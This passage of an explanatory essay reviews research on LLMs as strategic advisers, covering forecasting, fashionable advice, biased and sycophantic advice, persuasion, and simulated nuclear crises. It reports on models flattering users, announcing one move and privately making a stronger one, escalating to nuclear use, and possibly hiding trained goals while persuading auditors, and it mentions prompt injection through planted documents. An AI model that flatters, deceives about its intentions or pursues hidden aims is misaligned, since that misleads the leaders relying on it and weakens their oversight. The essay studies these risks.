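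The evaluators rated the accepted entrepreneurs' plans 0.55 standard deviations above those of the rejected ones, and GPT-3.5 closed about half of that gap for the weaker applicants. It had no measurable effect for the stronger ones. The entrepreneurs had already framed the problem by choosing and describing it. The evaluators judged how promising the plans looked on paper, and no one tried to build the companies, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI's plans would have made more money.

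Ranking strategies is a separate skill from writing them. In another study in the same paper, an LLM scored 138 business plans from a start-up competition, using the same ten criteria as the judges. The judges were venture capitalists and angel investors, who gave 541 evaluations in total. The researchers averaged the LLM's scores over three runs for each plan. The correlation with the judges' average scores was 0.52, so the LLM's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the judges'. The correlation held for plans written after the model's training data ended, so memorised results do not explain it.

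Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with outcomes. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde made this point about the 0.52 figure two years later, in their Kickstarter paper. If investors and LLMs share the same biases, they can agree closely and both be wrong. A model might score highly in such a test because it has learned what investors like to read. That is useful to an entrepreneur who wants funding, but much less useful to an investor looking for good companies that other investors overlook.

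*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) also used expert opinion as the benchmark. It compared LLMs' rankings with those of human experts for 60 AI-generated business models in one study and 60 from a competition in another, using several LLMs, prompts and assigned roles. Single LLM evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them tended to produce rankings that resembled the experts'.

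Combining answers helps with inconsistency more than with bias. Suppose an LLM's scores for the same plan vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, and it overrates software companies by 5 points. Averaging 25 answers cuts the random variation to 2 points, but the 5-point bias remains.

Combining forecasts brought essentially no improvement in the Kickstarter tournament. This may be because each model's ranking already drew on 58 comparisons per project, which had averaged out much of the noise. Neither groups of models nor teams of people and models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But a leader can't know beforehand which model will do best, so comparing the combined forecasts with those of a typical model would be more useful to her.

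Extrapolating to a new situation often depends on finding the right precedent. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight LLMs at matching business problems to analogous cases. People often overlooked valid analogies but rarely used bad ones. The LLMs rarely missed valid analogies, but they often added coherent-sounding ones that did not fit.

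For example, suppose a government has files on 100 past crises, 10 of which are useful guides to the current one. An official might name 5, of which 4 are useful, while an LLM names 30, of which 9 are useful. The LLM has found more than twice as many good precedents, but 21 of its 30 suggestions are misleading. Someone who knows the cases well enough to reject those 21 would gain a lot from the LLM's list, but a minister who picks whichever precedent sounds most persuasive would do better with the official's list.

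### Three proposed tools

Forethought describes three tools that would turn these abilities into a regular service for governments, companies and other organisations. It thinks basic versions are feasible with current LLMs, but is unsure how anyone would validate the results.

The first tool would produce forecasts on demand. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years, which is too vague to score. The system would propose several precise versions, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's top ten models by a given date. For each version, a model trained for forecasting would look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information and estimate a probability. The system would then use these estimates to answer the original question and explain where the precise versions differ from what the user probably meant. Developers could steadily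 improve the tool by scoring its forecasts when the questions resolve. The main concern raised is calibration, which is still inconsistent in current LLMs.

An automated scenario planner would explore what might happen rather than estimate what probably will. The user would describe a situation and a proposed action, and the system would identify the main actors and forces. LLMs would then play the actors, as people do in a war game, while another AI system would act as "game master" and decide the results of their moves. After hundreds of runs, the system would report how often each outcome occurred and which moments changed the outcome.

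Scenarios are much harder to validate, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. Developers can test the method on historical cases, look for inconsistencies or ask experts, but Forethought acknowledges that none of these checks fully settles whether the scenarios capture real dynamics or are just coherent stories. It also warns that a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows from its rulings.

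The statistics could easily mislead a user. If 240 of 300 runs end in a negotiated settlement, the usual margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either side of 80 per cent. That margin shows only how precisely the runs measure the simulator's own tendencies. If the game master makes negotiations succeed too often, another 3,000 runs will only estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. The planner could still help users find possibilities they had missed, which Forethought sees as the traditional purpose of scenario planning.

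The remaining tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It would keep a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. When a user selected a news story, the tool would connect it to the database, work out who stands to gain and list a few possible explanations with the evidence for each. If a company blamed a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blamed an insider, the tool could estimate how likely each account was.

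Public sources often contain the least information where strategic analysis would be most valuable, because people hide what matters most. They would also have more reason to reveal information selectively once they knew rivals were using AI to analyse it. A model can easily produce plausible theories about a government's motives, but the public evidence may never show which is right. Forethought suggests starting with subjects where the truth eventually comes out, such as company behaviour around earnings reports, and publishing where the system does well and badly.

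### Do LLMs recommend whatever is fashionable?

If LLMs learn strategy from what people write about it, they may recommend what is popular rather than what suits the case. A team led from Esade Business School in Barcelona tested this in 2026 and called the result "trendslop". Rogelberg (2026) describes the tests in the Fortune article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two answers to a business dilemma, such as whether to pursue long-term or short-term growth, or whether to use technology to automate workers' jobs or to augment them.

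The seven models' choices usually clustered around the same option, although the researchers expected them to vary if the models were responding to the details of each situation. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for an analysis of pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, regardless of context.

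The team traces the pattern to training data, where "augmentation" tends to appear in approving passages and "commoditisation" in disapproving ones, so models learn the associations along with the words. This is plausible, but the clustering alone doesn't establish it, because models' answers would also cluster if one option were usually better.

No one knew the correct answers to these dilemmas, so a shared preference does not prove that the advice was bad. Suppose 70 per cent of companies facing a certain choice do better by augmenting their workers and 30 per cent by automating their jobs, and a scenario contains no clue about which kind of company it describes. An adviser who always recommends augmenting is right 70 per cent of the time. An adviser who recommends augmenting at random in 70 per cent of cases, and automating in the rest, is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7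 + 0.3 × 0.3). Varied advice is better only if it varies with details that affect which choice is right.

The trendslop researchers still have good reason to worry. An adviser who gives everyone the same recommendation gives a leader no information about her own company. If she already knows that augmenting works for 70 per cent of companies, being told to augment leaves her estimate of its chance of working for hers at 70 per cent. Suppose the scenario did contain enough detail for a careful analyst to be right 80 per cent of the time, whichever option was better. Always recommending augmentation would be only 10 percentage points less accurate overall, but it would be wrong for every company that ought to automate. Competitors who asked the same models could also end up with the same plan.

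A more decisive test would change one fact that ought to reverse the answer, such as how long a company's cash will last. A company with only six weeks of cash can't put long-term growth first, even if that strategy is in fashion. If a model recommends long-term growth to that company as readily as to one with ten years of reserves, evaluators can tell that its advice is bad without waiting for the outcome.

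Some of the dilemmas also have no correct answer until someone states a goal. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tested LLMs on experiments that economists and psychologists designed to reveal human biases. Advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, but in tasks about preferences, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers. In a choice between long-term and short-term growth, each policy's effect on the company is a matter of fact, but how much the owners want profits this year is a preference. If a user does not state the goal, the model has to assume one, and the seven models may have assumed similar goals.

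The researchers still think LLMs are useful for finding alternatives and blind spots. They suggest that a leader who knows a model's leanings can challenge them. For example, she could ask the model for the strongest argument for automating, then check whether the facts it relies on are true of her company.

### Can a system that learns from the past do strategy?

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, argues that AI cannot do strategy at all. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, his view is that AI learns what is typical of a population and recombines correlations from past data, whereas strategy requires people to reason forward about causes and construct something new. Csaszar and colleagues, drawing partly on Felin's work, list the related concerns that LLMs may reproduce conventional strategies and may miss what is particular to one firm. If Felin's argument is right, we would expect to see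 something like trendslop.

McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that nobody can find the next breakthrough simply by mining descriptions of earlier ones. But he thinks that most strategic tasks do not need a breakthrough, and that LLMs can be powerful assistants for those tasks.

On the performance-based view, a system's results matter more than how it reaches them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* recalls a joke by Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech-recognition laboratory, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. His engineers did better by letting the system learn from data than by building in a theory of language. Algorithmic trading likewise spread once firms could measure that the software did better. Felipe Csaszar, who took part in the same debate as Felin, argues that the key question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which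 present actions lead to better outcomes. The essay's editors grant that causal models may still be essential, because competitors react, people game the measures and feedback on the biggest decisions is sparse.

The Kickstarter results are evidence against the broad version of Felin's argument. All 30 projects were new to the models, yet several models ranked them better than the managers and investors did. A system that learns only from the past can predict new cases when they resemble old ones in relevant ways. A good deal of strategists' work involves such cases, including much of takeover screening.

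The results don't bear on his narrower claim that AI cannot construct a strategy without a close precedent. The performance-based reply is also weak here, because it needs a record of results and nobody has one for level 4. The human record is less impressive than it looks, because people remember successes like Walmart and the Apple Macintosh, while few remember the founders whose equally original theories failed. A fair comparison at this level would require collecting new strategies from both people and AI before launch, funding a sample of each, and counting the failures.

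## What if the adviser flatters, persuades or has aims of its own?

Tests of forecasting and planning measure how well an AI system can work out an answer, but a leader relies on the answer it gives her, which may be different if the system has learned to please its users or serves somebody else's interests. Decades before LLMs existed, economists studied advice from people with a stake in the decision, and their main result was that a sensible listener can learn only a limited amount from it.

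### Advice from an interested party

Suppose a minister must decide how much of a £1 billion reserve to spend on air defence. Only her adviser, an air force general, has studied the facts that determine the right amount. Before she hears from him, she thinks every amount from nothing to £1 billion is equally likely to be right. The general knows the right amount but always wants her to spend £100 million more than that. Each of them measures the harm from a decision by the square of its distance from their own ideal amount, so large misses count for much more than small ones.

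If the minister believed any figure the general gave, he would add £100 million to it. If she expected that and subtracted £100 million, he would add £200 million, and so on, so she can't rely on an exact figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such an adviser can credibly convey only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. With this general there are two ranges, "below £300 million" and "above £300 million".

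The border is £300 million because at that amount the general likes the minister's two possible responses equally. She spends the midpoint of whichever range he reports, which is £150 million for "below" and £650 million for "above". When the right amount is £300 million, he wants £400 million, and both responses miss that by £250 million. He prefers "below" whenever the right amount is lower and "above" whenever it is higher, so he has no reason to lie about the range and she can believe him.

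On a scale from 0 to 1, where b is the adviser's bias, each range is 4b wider than the one beneath it. With two ranges, the lower one has a width of

**½ − 2b**

This is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1 and falls to zero when the bias reaches 0.25. A general who wanted an extra £250 million would say "above" whatever he knew, so the minister should ignore him. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) tabulates the listener's average squared loss for several biases. The square root of that loss gives the minister's typical error in pounds.

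| General's bias | Ranges he can convey | Minister's typical error | Error if he decided himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 7 | £57 million | £10 million |
| £50 million | 3 | £126 million | £50 million |
| £100 million | 2 | £176 million | £100 million |
| £200 million | 2 | £247 million | £200 million |
| £250 million | 1 (no information) | £289 million | £250 million |

The last column shows that, in every row, the minister would do better to let the general spend the money than to listen to him and decide for herself, because the information lost when she guards against his bias does her more harm than the bias would. But this holds only if she knows how large his bias is. If she hands him the decision and he wants £500 million more than she does, she will do much worse than if she had ignored him.

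### Does the theory fit an AI model?

An LLM can produce any message as easily as any other, and the minister often can't verify what it writes. It may also have processed thousands of documents that she hasn't read.

The theory assumes that she knows the adviser's bias, which fits an LLM badly. She can tell from a general's uniform which way he probably leans, but an LLM's leanings come from its training, and she may not know their size or even their direction. The theory also assumes that adviser and listener each predict the other's behaviour correctly, a condition that game theorists call equilibrium. In a 2017 lecture, *Modeling Strategic Communication*, Crawford says people can reach it by learning from many similar situations or by thinking through each other's reasoning. Strategic decisions are too rare for that kind of learning, and in experiments people seldom reason that far. They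 tend to start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust by a step or two. A message can therefore sway a listener even when the speaker's interests are directly opposed to hers, although in equilibrium she would ignore it.

LLMs don't behave like the general either. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the adviser in this game. Each model learned the true state, a number between 0 and 1, along with its bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one message. The study collected 39,569 messages and excluded one model from the pooled results because it broke the required format too often. With a bias of 0.12, where the theory allows only two ranges, the models' messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. In the basic versions of the game, the models announced the true number plus their bias.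 Telling them to be honest, rather than to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

An LLM that did this in the minister's case would recommend £600 million when the right amount was £500 million. If she knew its bias, she could subtract £100 million and get the exact answer, which a strategic general would never give her. If she took the figure at face value, she would overspend by £100 million every time, so she would need to find out how large the bias was. The experiment was reported in a preprint, mostly by independent researchers, and studied biases stated as a number in the prompt. A bias that comes from training may not be a constant amount.

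### Flattery

A sycophantic model's advice leans towards whatever its user already seems to think, so its bias has no fixed direction, unlike that of the general who always wants more spending.

Training on human approval can teach a model to flatter users without anyone intending it. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose users are mistaken on 3 of every 10 questions, and approve of 80 per cent of answers that agree with them and 60 per cent of answers that correct them. A model that always agrees wins approval 80 per cent of the time, while one that is always right wins it 74 per cent of the time, so training favours the model that agrees. The problem is probably worse for strategic questions, because a rater can quickly look up a date but can't quickly check whether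 a takeover will pay off in five years.

Customers may also push developers toward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants given a choice between a sycophantic AI and more balanced ones picked the sycophantic one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

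A sycophantic system can mislead without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising sequence" and a user suspects "numbers that rise by two". A system that picks examples to suit the user's guess will offer 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sequences fit the true rule, but neither can reveal the user's mistake, as a random example such as 3, 7, 20 would. The paper shows mathematically that such examples make even a perfectly rational user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first and third rounds, though individuals varied widely. A chief executive who asks for precedents in which a rival backed down could get a list of real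 cases and be misled in the same way.

Other experiments looked at how sycophancy affects judgement in quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. People read an AI's reply to a hypothetical dilemma in one experiment, and discussed a past conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds in the other. Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

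Knowing about the problem may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with an AI system. Some saw a label warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The label lowered their trust in the system and made it seem less objective, but it didn't reliably reduce the system's effect on how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Many users also have nothing to alert them to the problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites one study in which sycophantic answers significantly shifted the choices people made with AI's help, and another in which users were unlikely to notice the sycophancy.

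When an adviser is sycophantic, its agreement is weaker evidence than an honest adviser's, but its disagreement is just as strong. In the earlier example, the honest adviser was right 85 per cent of the time, and its recommendation to act raised the leader's probability of good conditions from 0.6 to 0.895. Now suppose she already leans towards acting, and the adviser echoes her view half the time and gives its honest judgement otherwise. Its recommendation to act should raise her probability only to 0.71. If it recommends holding, her probability should fall to 0.21, the same as with the honest adviser, because a flatterer would contradict her only if its judgement differed from hers. Krafton's chief executive got an unwelcome answer of this kind when ChatGPT told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and he should have given it more weight than the plan for a fight that he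 went on to follow.

### Persuasion

A persuasive adviser can change a leader's views as well as reinforce them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current AI is. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities ran four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

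In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI assigned to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

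| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words in under a second. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

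The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

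These results are a strong reason not to treat a convincing case as a sign of a correct one. If an AI system can talk a leader into acting 80 per cent of the time, whether conditions are good or bad, then being convinced should not change her estimate of the chance that conditions are good. Long arguments are also hard to check. If each of 37 claims independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 2 per cent. On average three or four will be false, and a busy minister can't find them in an afternoon. More information can still leave people better informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, but that depends on its accuracy. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

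It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a cabinet room. The participants were paid volunteers with no stake in their answers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring in strategy than in an election campaign, because a leader may give an irreversible order before the effect wears off.

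### Whose aims does the adviser serve?

An AI system may also favour the interests of the company that owns it. If a government asks an LLM whether to delay the release of powerful AI models, the company that built the LLM may have a lot of money at stake in the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence contests of persuasion by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. They did not test this, but they did show that an instruction is enough to make current models argue effectively for an assigned position. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* likewise shifted their figures when the prompt included a payoff rule. Whoever writes a system's hidden instructions could therefore bias its advice quite easily, but these findings are not evidence that any developer has done so to a government or company.

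Outsiders can interfere through the documents a system reads. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that instructions hidden in a web page or file can change how an LLM behaves, an attack called prompt injection. Planting false or one-sided material is cruder and may be harder to spot. A company that expects a takeover bid could publish gloomy technical notes about its own products, knowing that the bidder's software will summarise them. The bidder's model would then give misleading advice even if the model itself were unbiased. The general danger is real, but it is not known whether anyone has changed a major strategic decision this way.

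The most speculative possibility is that a model acquires a goal in training, conceals it and promotes that goal through its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system might try to persuade even its auditors. The models in their experiments pursued only aims the researchers assigned, so the results bear on how well such a system could persuade, not on whether it would try.

*Truthful AI Advisors* offers some evidence on a related ability, which is being vague in the way that suits a biased adviser. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges a strategic adviser would use, the newer reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model. Older models without reasoning almost never did. The newer models can therefore be strategically vague, but they didn't do it unprompted. This is mildly reassuring about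 the models tested but less so about their successors, because it depends on how models are inclined to behave and not on what they are unable to do.

### Do people choose advisers who agree with them?

Leaders can usually choose among several AI systems, and flattery will do more harm if they pick the most agreeable one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their conclusions or one that shares their reasons. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

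Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who valued friendship over achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because it would show her friend that she cared. Another also recommended the party, but because it would help her reputation. The third appealed to friendship but recommended staying at home, because she would be a better friend if she did not overstretch herself. The adviser that shared participants' values but recommended the opposite decision received 40 per cent of choices, compared with 31 per cent for the one that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision.

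This is encouraging, but the preference for a dissenting adviser was modest. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60 per cent of choices, compared with the 67 per cent expected if people chose at random. The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, where no adviser was a consistent favourite. Participants preferred to use none of the advisers in 12 per cent of choices when the AI would only be consulted and 38 per cent when it would act for them.

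The two studies put people in different positions, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that most people pick a sycophantic AI over a balanced one. Park and colleagues showed participants short replies to hypothetical dilemmas side by side, so participants could read the dissenting answer without giving up the agreeable ones. Someone in a long conversation about her own life has more reason to want comfort, and a leader under attack from rivals is arguably closer to her situation.

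The experiments on quarrels between friends are imperfect evidence about wars and takeovers, because leaders have staff who can object, opponents who react and, sometimes, boards or parliaments to answer to. But personal and strategic dilemmas both lack an agreed right answer to check the advice against, and in both the adviser often hears only one party's account. The experiments probably apply best to strategic decisions that have become personal. Krafton's chief executive was afraid of looking like a pushover, and such a person will be less likely to settle if an adviser makes him feel more justified. The experiments are much weaker evidence about technical questions, such as how many ships a port can unload in a week.

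### Human advisers flatter too

Human advisers have these faults too. Officials tell ministers what they want to hear because ministers control promotions. An investment bank that earns its fee only if a takeover goes through has an interest in recommending it. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion. They note that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with whatever it replaces. An LLM that gives slightly biased advice could still be better than a banker with a $5 million fee at stake.

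The difference in scale is clearest for persuasion. A gifted human advocate can try to persuade one minister at a time, while a single AI system can hold separate conversations with every minister, their advisers and the officials who draft their papers, and write several times as much to each as the human would.

Bias and sycophancy also cause different problems when several people rely on the same model. Suppose a leader averages figures from four human advisers, each biased by £100 million, upwards or downwards independently of the others. Her average will typically be off by £50 million. If all four took their figures from one model with a £100 million bias, averaging would remove none of the error. This is the problem of correlated errors again, with a bias in place of a mistake. A sycophantic model, by contrast, may tell a hawkish minister that a strike is justified and a cautious one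 that patience is wise. Both will then arrive at the meeting believing that an outside source has confirmed their view, which could deepen a disagreement that the model might otherwise have settled.

An individual user will find it harder to detect bias in an AI adviser than in a human one, but an organisation will find it easier. A minister knows who employs her general and how he has behaved before, and she can dismiss him if he misleads her. She has fewer clues about a chatbot, and the warning-label experiment suggests that suspicion alone won't protect her. But nobody can put 200 versions of the same briefing question to a general and compare his answers, because he would remember the earlier ones and guess the purpose. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did the equivalent with each model at every level of bias. At the smallest bias, 99.5 per cent of the figures were within 0.002 of the truth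 plus the bias. A ministry could test a model in much the same way before relying on it, but the results would be useful only if the model behaved the same when advising the minister.

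## What have simulated war crises shown?

Researchers can test how an LLM behaves when the stakes are high by putting it in a simulated crisis. In most published simulations, the model plays a leader, deciding for a country while software carries out its decisions. In others, it plays an adviser and recommends a move to someone else. The adviser's role is more realistic because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). But the results that made headlines come from models that played leaders.

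In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five LLMs, all now outdated, run eight invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a crisis lasting 14 simulated days, with 27 actions available to the models, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began neutrally. But peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

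### Two LLMs in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models lead rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has far more warheads, and the other has far more troops. Each turn has four steps:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its rival's credibility and its own judgement.
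2. It forecasts the rival's next move.
3. It announces what it will do, then privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The software reveals both actions at once and moves territory towards the side that escalated further.

The actions form an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder has 30 rungs, from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models receive only descriptions of the rungs, not the score from −95 to 1,000 that the software gives each one. Each model is also given a record of what its rival announced and did over the last five turns, and serious betrayals stay in the record for longer. A side wins outright if it gains enough territory. Otherwise, the balance of territory at the end determines the result.

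Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The table's rows on winning exclude the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Moves that matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
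| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. On the middle rungs, which run from a nuclear test to a tactical strike, 70 per cent of its moves went further than it had announced, and its rivals failed to adjust. Gemini was erratic at every level. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which players were warned that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals took territory from it at little risk.

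GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use or higher in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. In one game, it mostly announced stronger action than it took for 18 turns, then ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive for that turn.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios that contained them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the leaders were told that their country or government would not survive defeat, while the scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and the balance of power. GPT-5.2 may therefore have reacted to the stakes as much as to the time limit. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate these effects.

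Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions.

Threats rarely made a rival back down. Rivals de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a move on any nuclear rung of the escalation ladder, the lowest of which is an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After tactical nuclear use or higher, the figure is 18 per cent in the main text of Payne's paper and 14 per cent in its appendix. Payne's summary of the paper, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical nuclear use, but in the paper it covers all the nuclear rungs.

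### What the 95 per cent counts

The study's best-known figure is that at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 95 per cent of games. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself in a dispute over alliances, where neither side went beyond the first nuclear rung in 40 turns. This figure is easy to confuse with the paper's figure for nuclear signals, which at least one side made in all 21 games and both sides made in 20, also 95 per cent. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a news item from Payne's university, King's College London, gives 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent for threats of strategic nuclear strikes.

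So the figure does refer to nuclear use, but it may be slightly too high, because two of the rungs above tactical use are threats to destroy cities, and three times a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The simulation also included accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear rung, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising its move by one to three rungs. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make a crisis worse. The objection is fair, and it matters most for all-out nuclear war, the rarest outcome. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents that happened after it had chosen a lower rung.

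Counting games also makes nuclear use look more common than counting decisions would. The average game had about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 9 per cent chance of reaching tactical nuclear use, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rate per decision is more relevant to an official who asks an LLM for one recommendation.

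### Did the game reward escalation?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) is the fullest criticism of the study. Ankit Panda, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, at the University of California, Berkeley, both work on wargames. They praise Payne's design but warn against reading too much into behaviour in highly stylised settings. Payne does not seem to have published a reply, although he anticipates some of their points in his paper.

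The rules of his game support the warning, because a model that never conceded was largely playing the game well. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher rung, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, so a concession always gained less than standing still. Nuclear war wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. In one game between two copies of Claude, a side close to defeat threatened its rival's cities while the rival chose a lesser nuclear threat, and the gap between the two moves was enough to win it the game. In the scenario about alliances, leaders were also told that they would lose allies if they backed down.

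In a later article in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that published Panda and Reddie's essay, researchers tested the effect of the rules by changing them. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

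Models respond differently to the same incentives, so incentives alone do not explain their choices. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made the incentive to launch a nuclear strike as strong as possible. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told them in the prompt that their leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. In one version, the country was already certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

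These results also cast doubt on the "personalities" that Payne describes. In his games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude was aggressive. In Touchent's game, they were reversed. Touchent used newer Claude models than Payne did, but the same GPT-5.2, set to reason less. GPT-5.2 behaved more as it had in Payne's games with deadlines, which resemble Touchent's in having a final turn. A government that chose GPT-5.2 as a cautious adviser because of the games without deadlines would be relying on a trait that depends heavily on the situation.

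### Did the models learn escalation from their reading?

Panda and Reddie attribute LLMs' escalation to training on public text, which they say gives a distorted picture of nuclear decisions. Most classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer deal with backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

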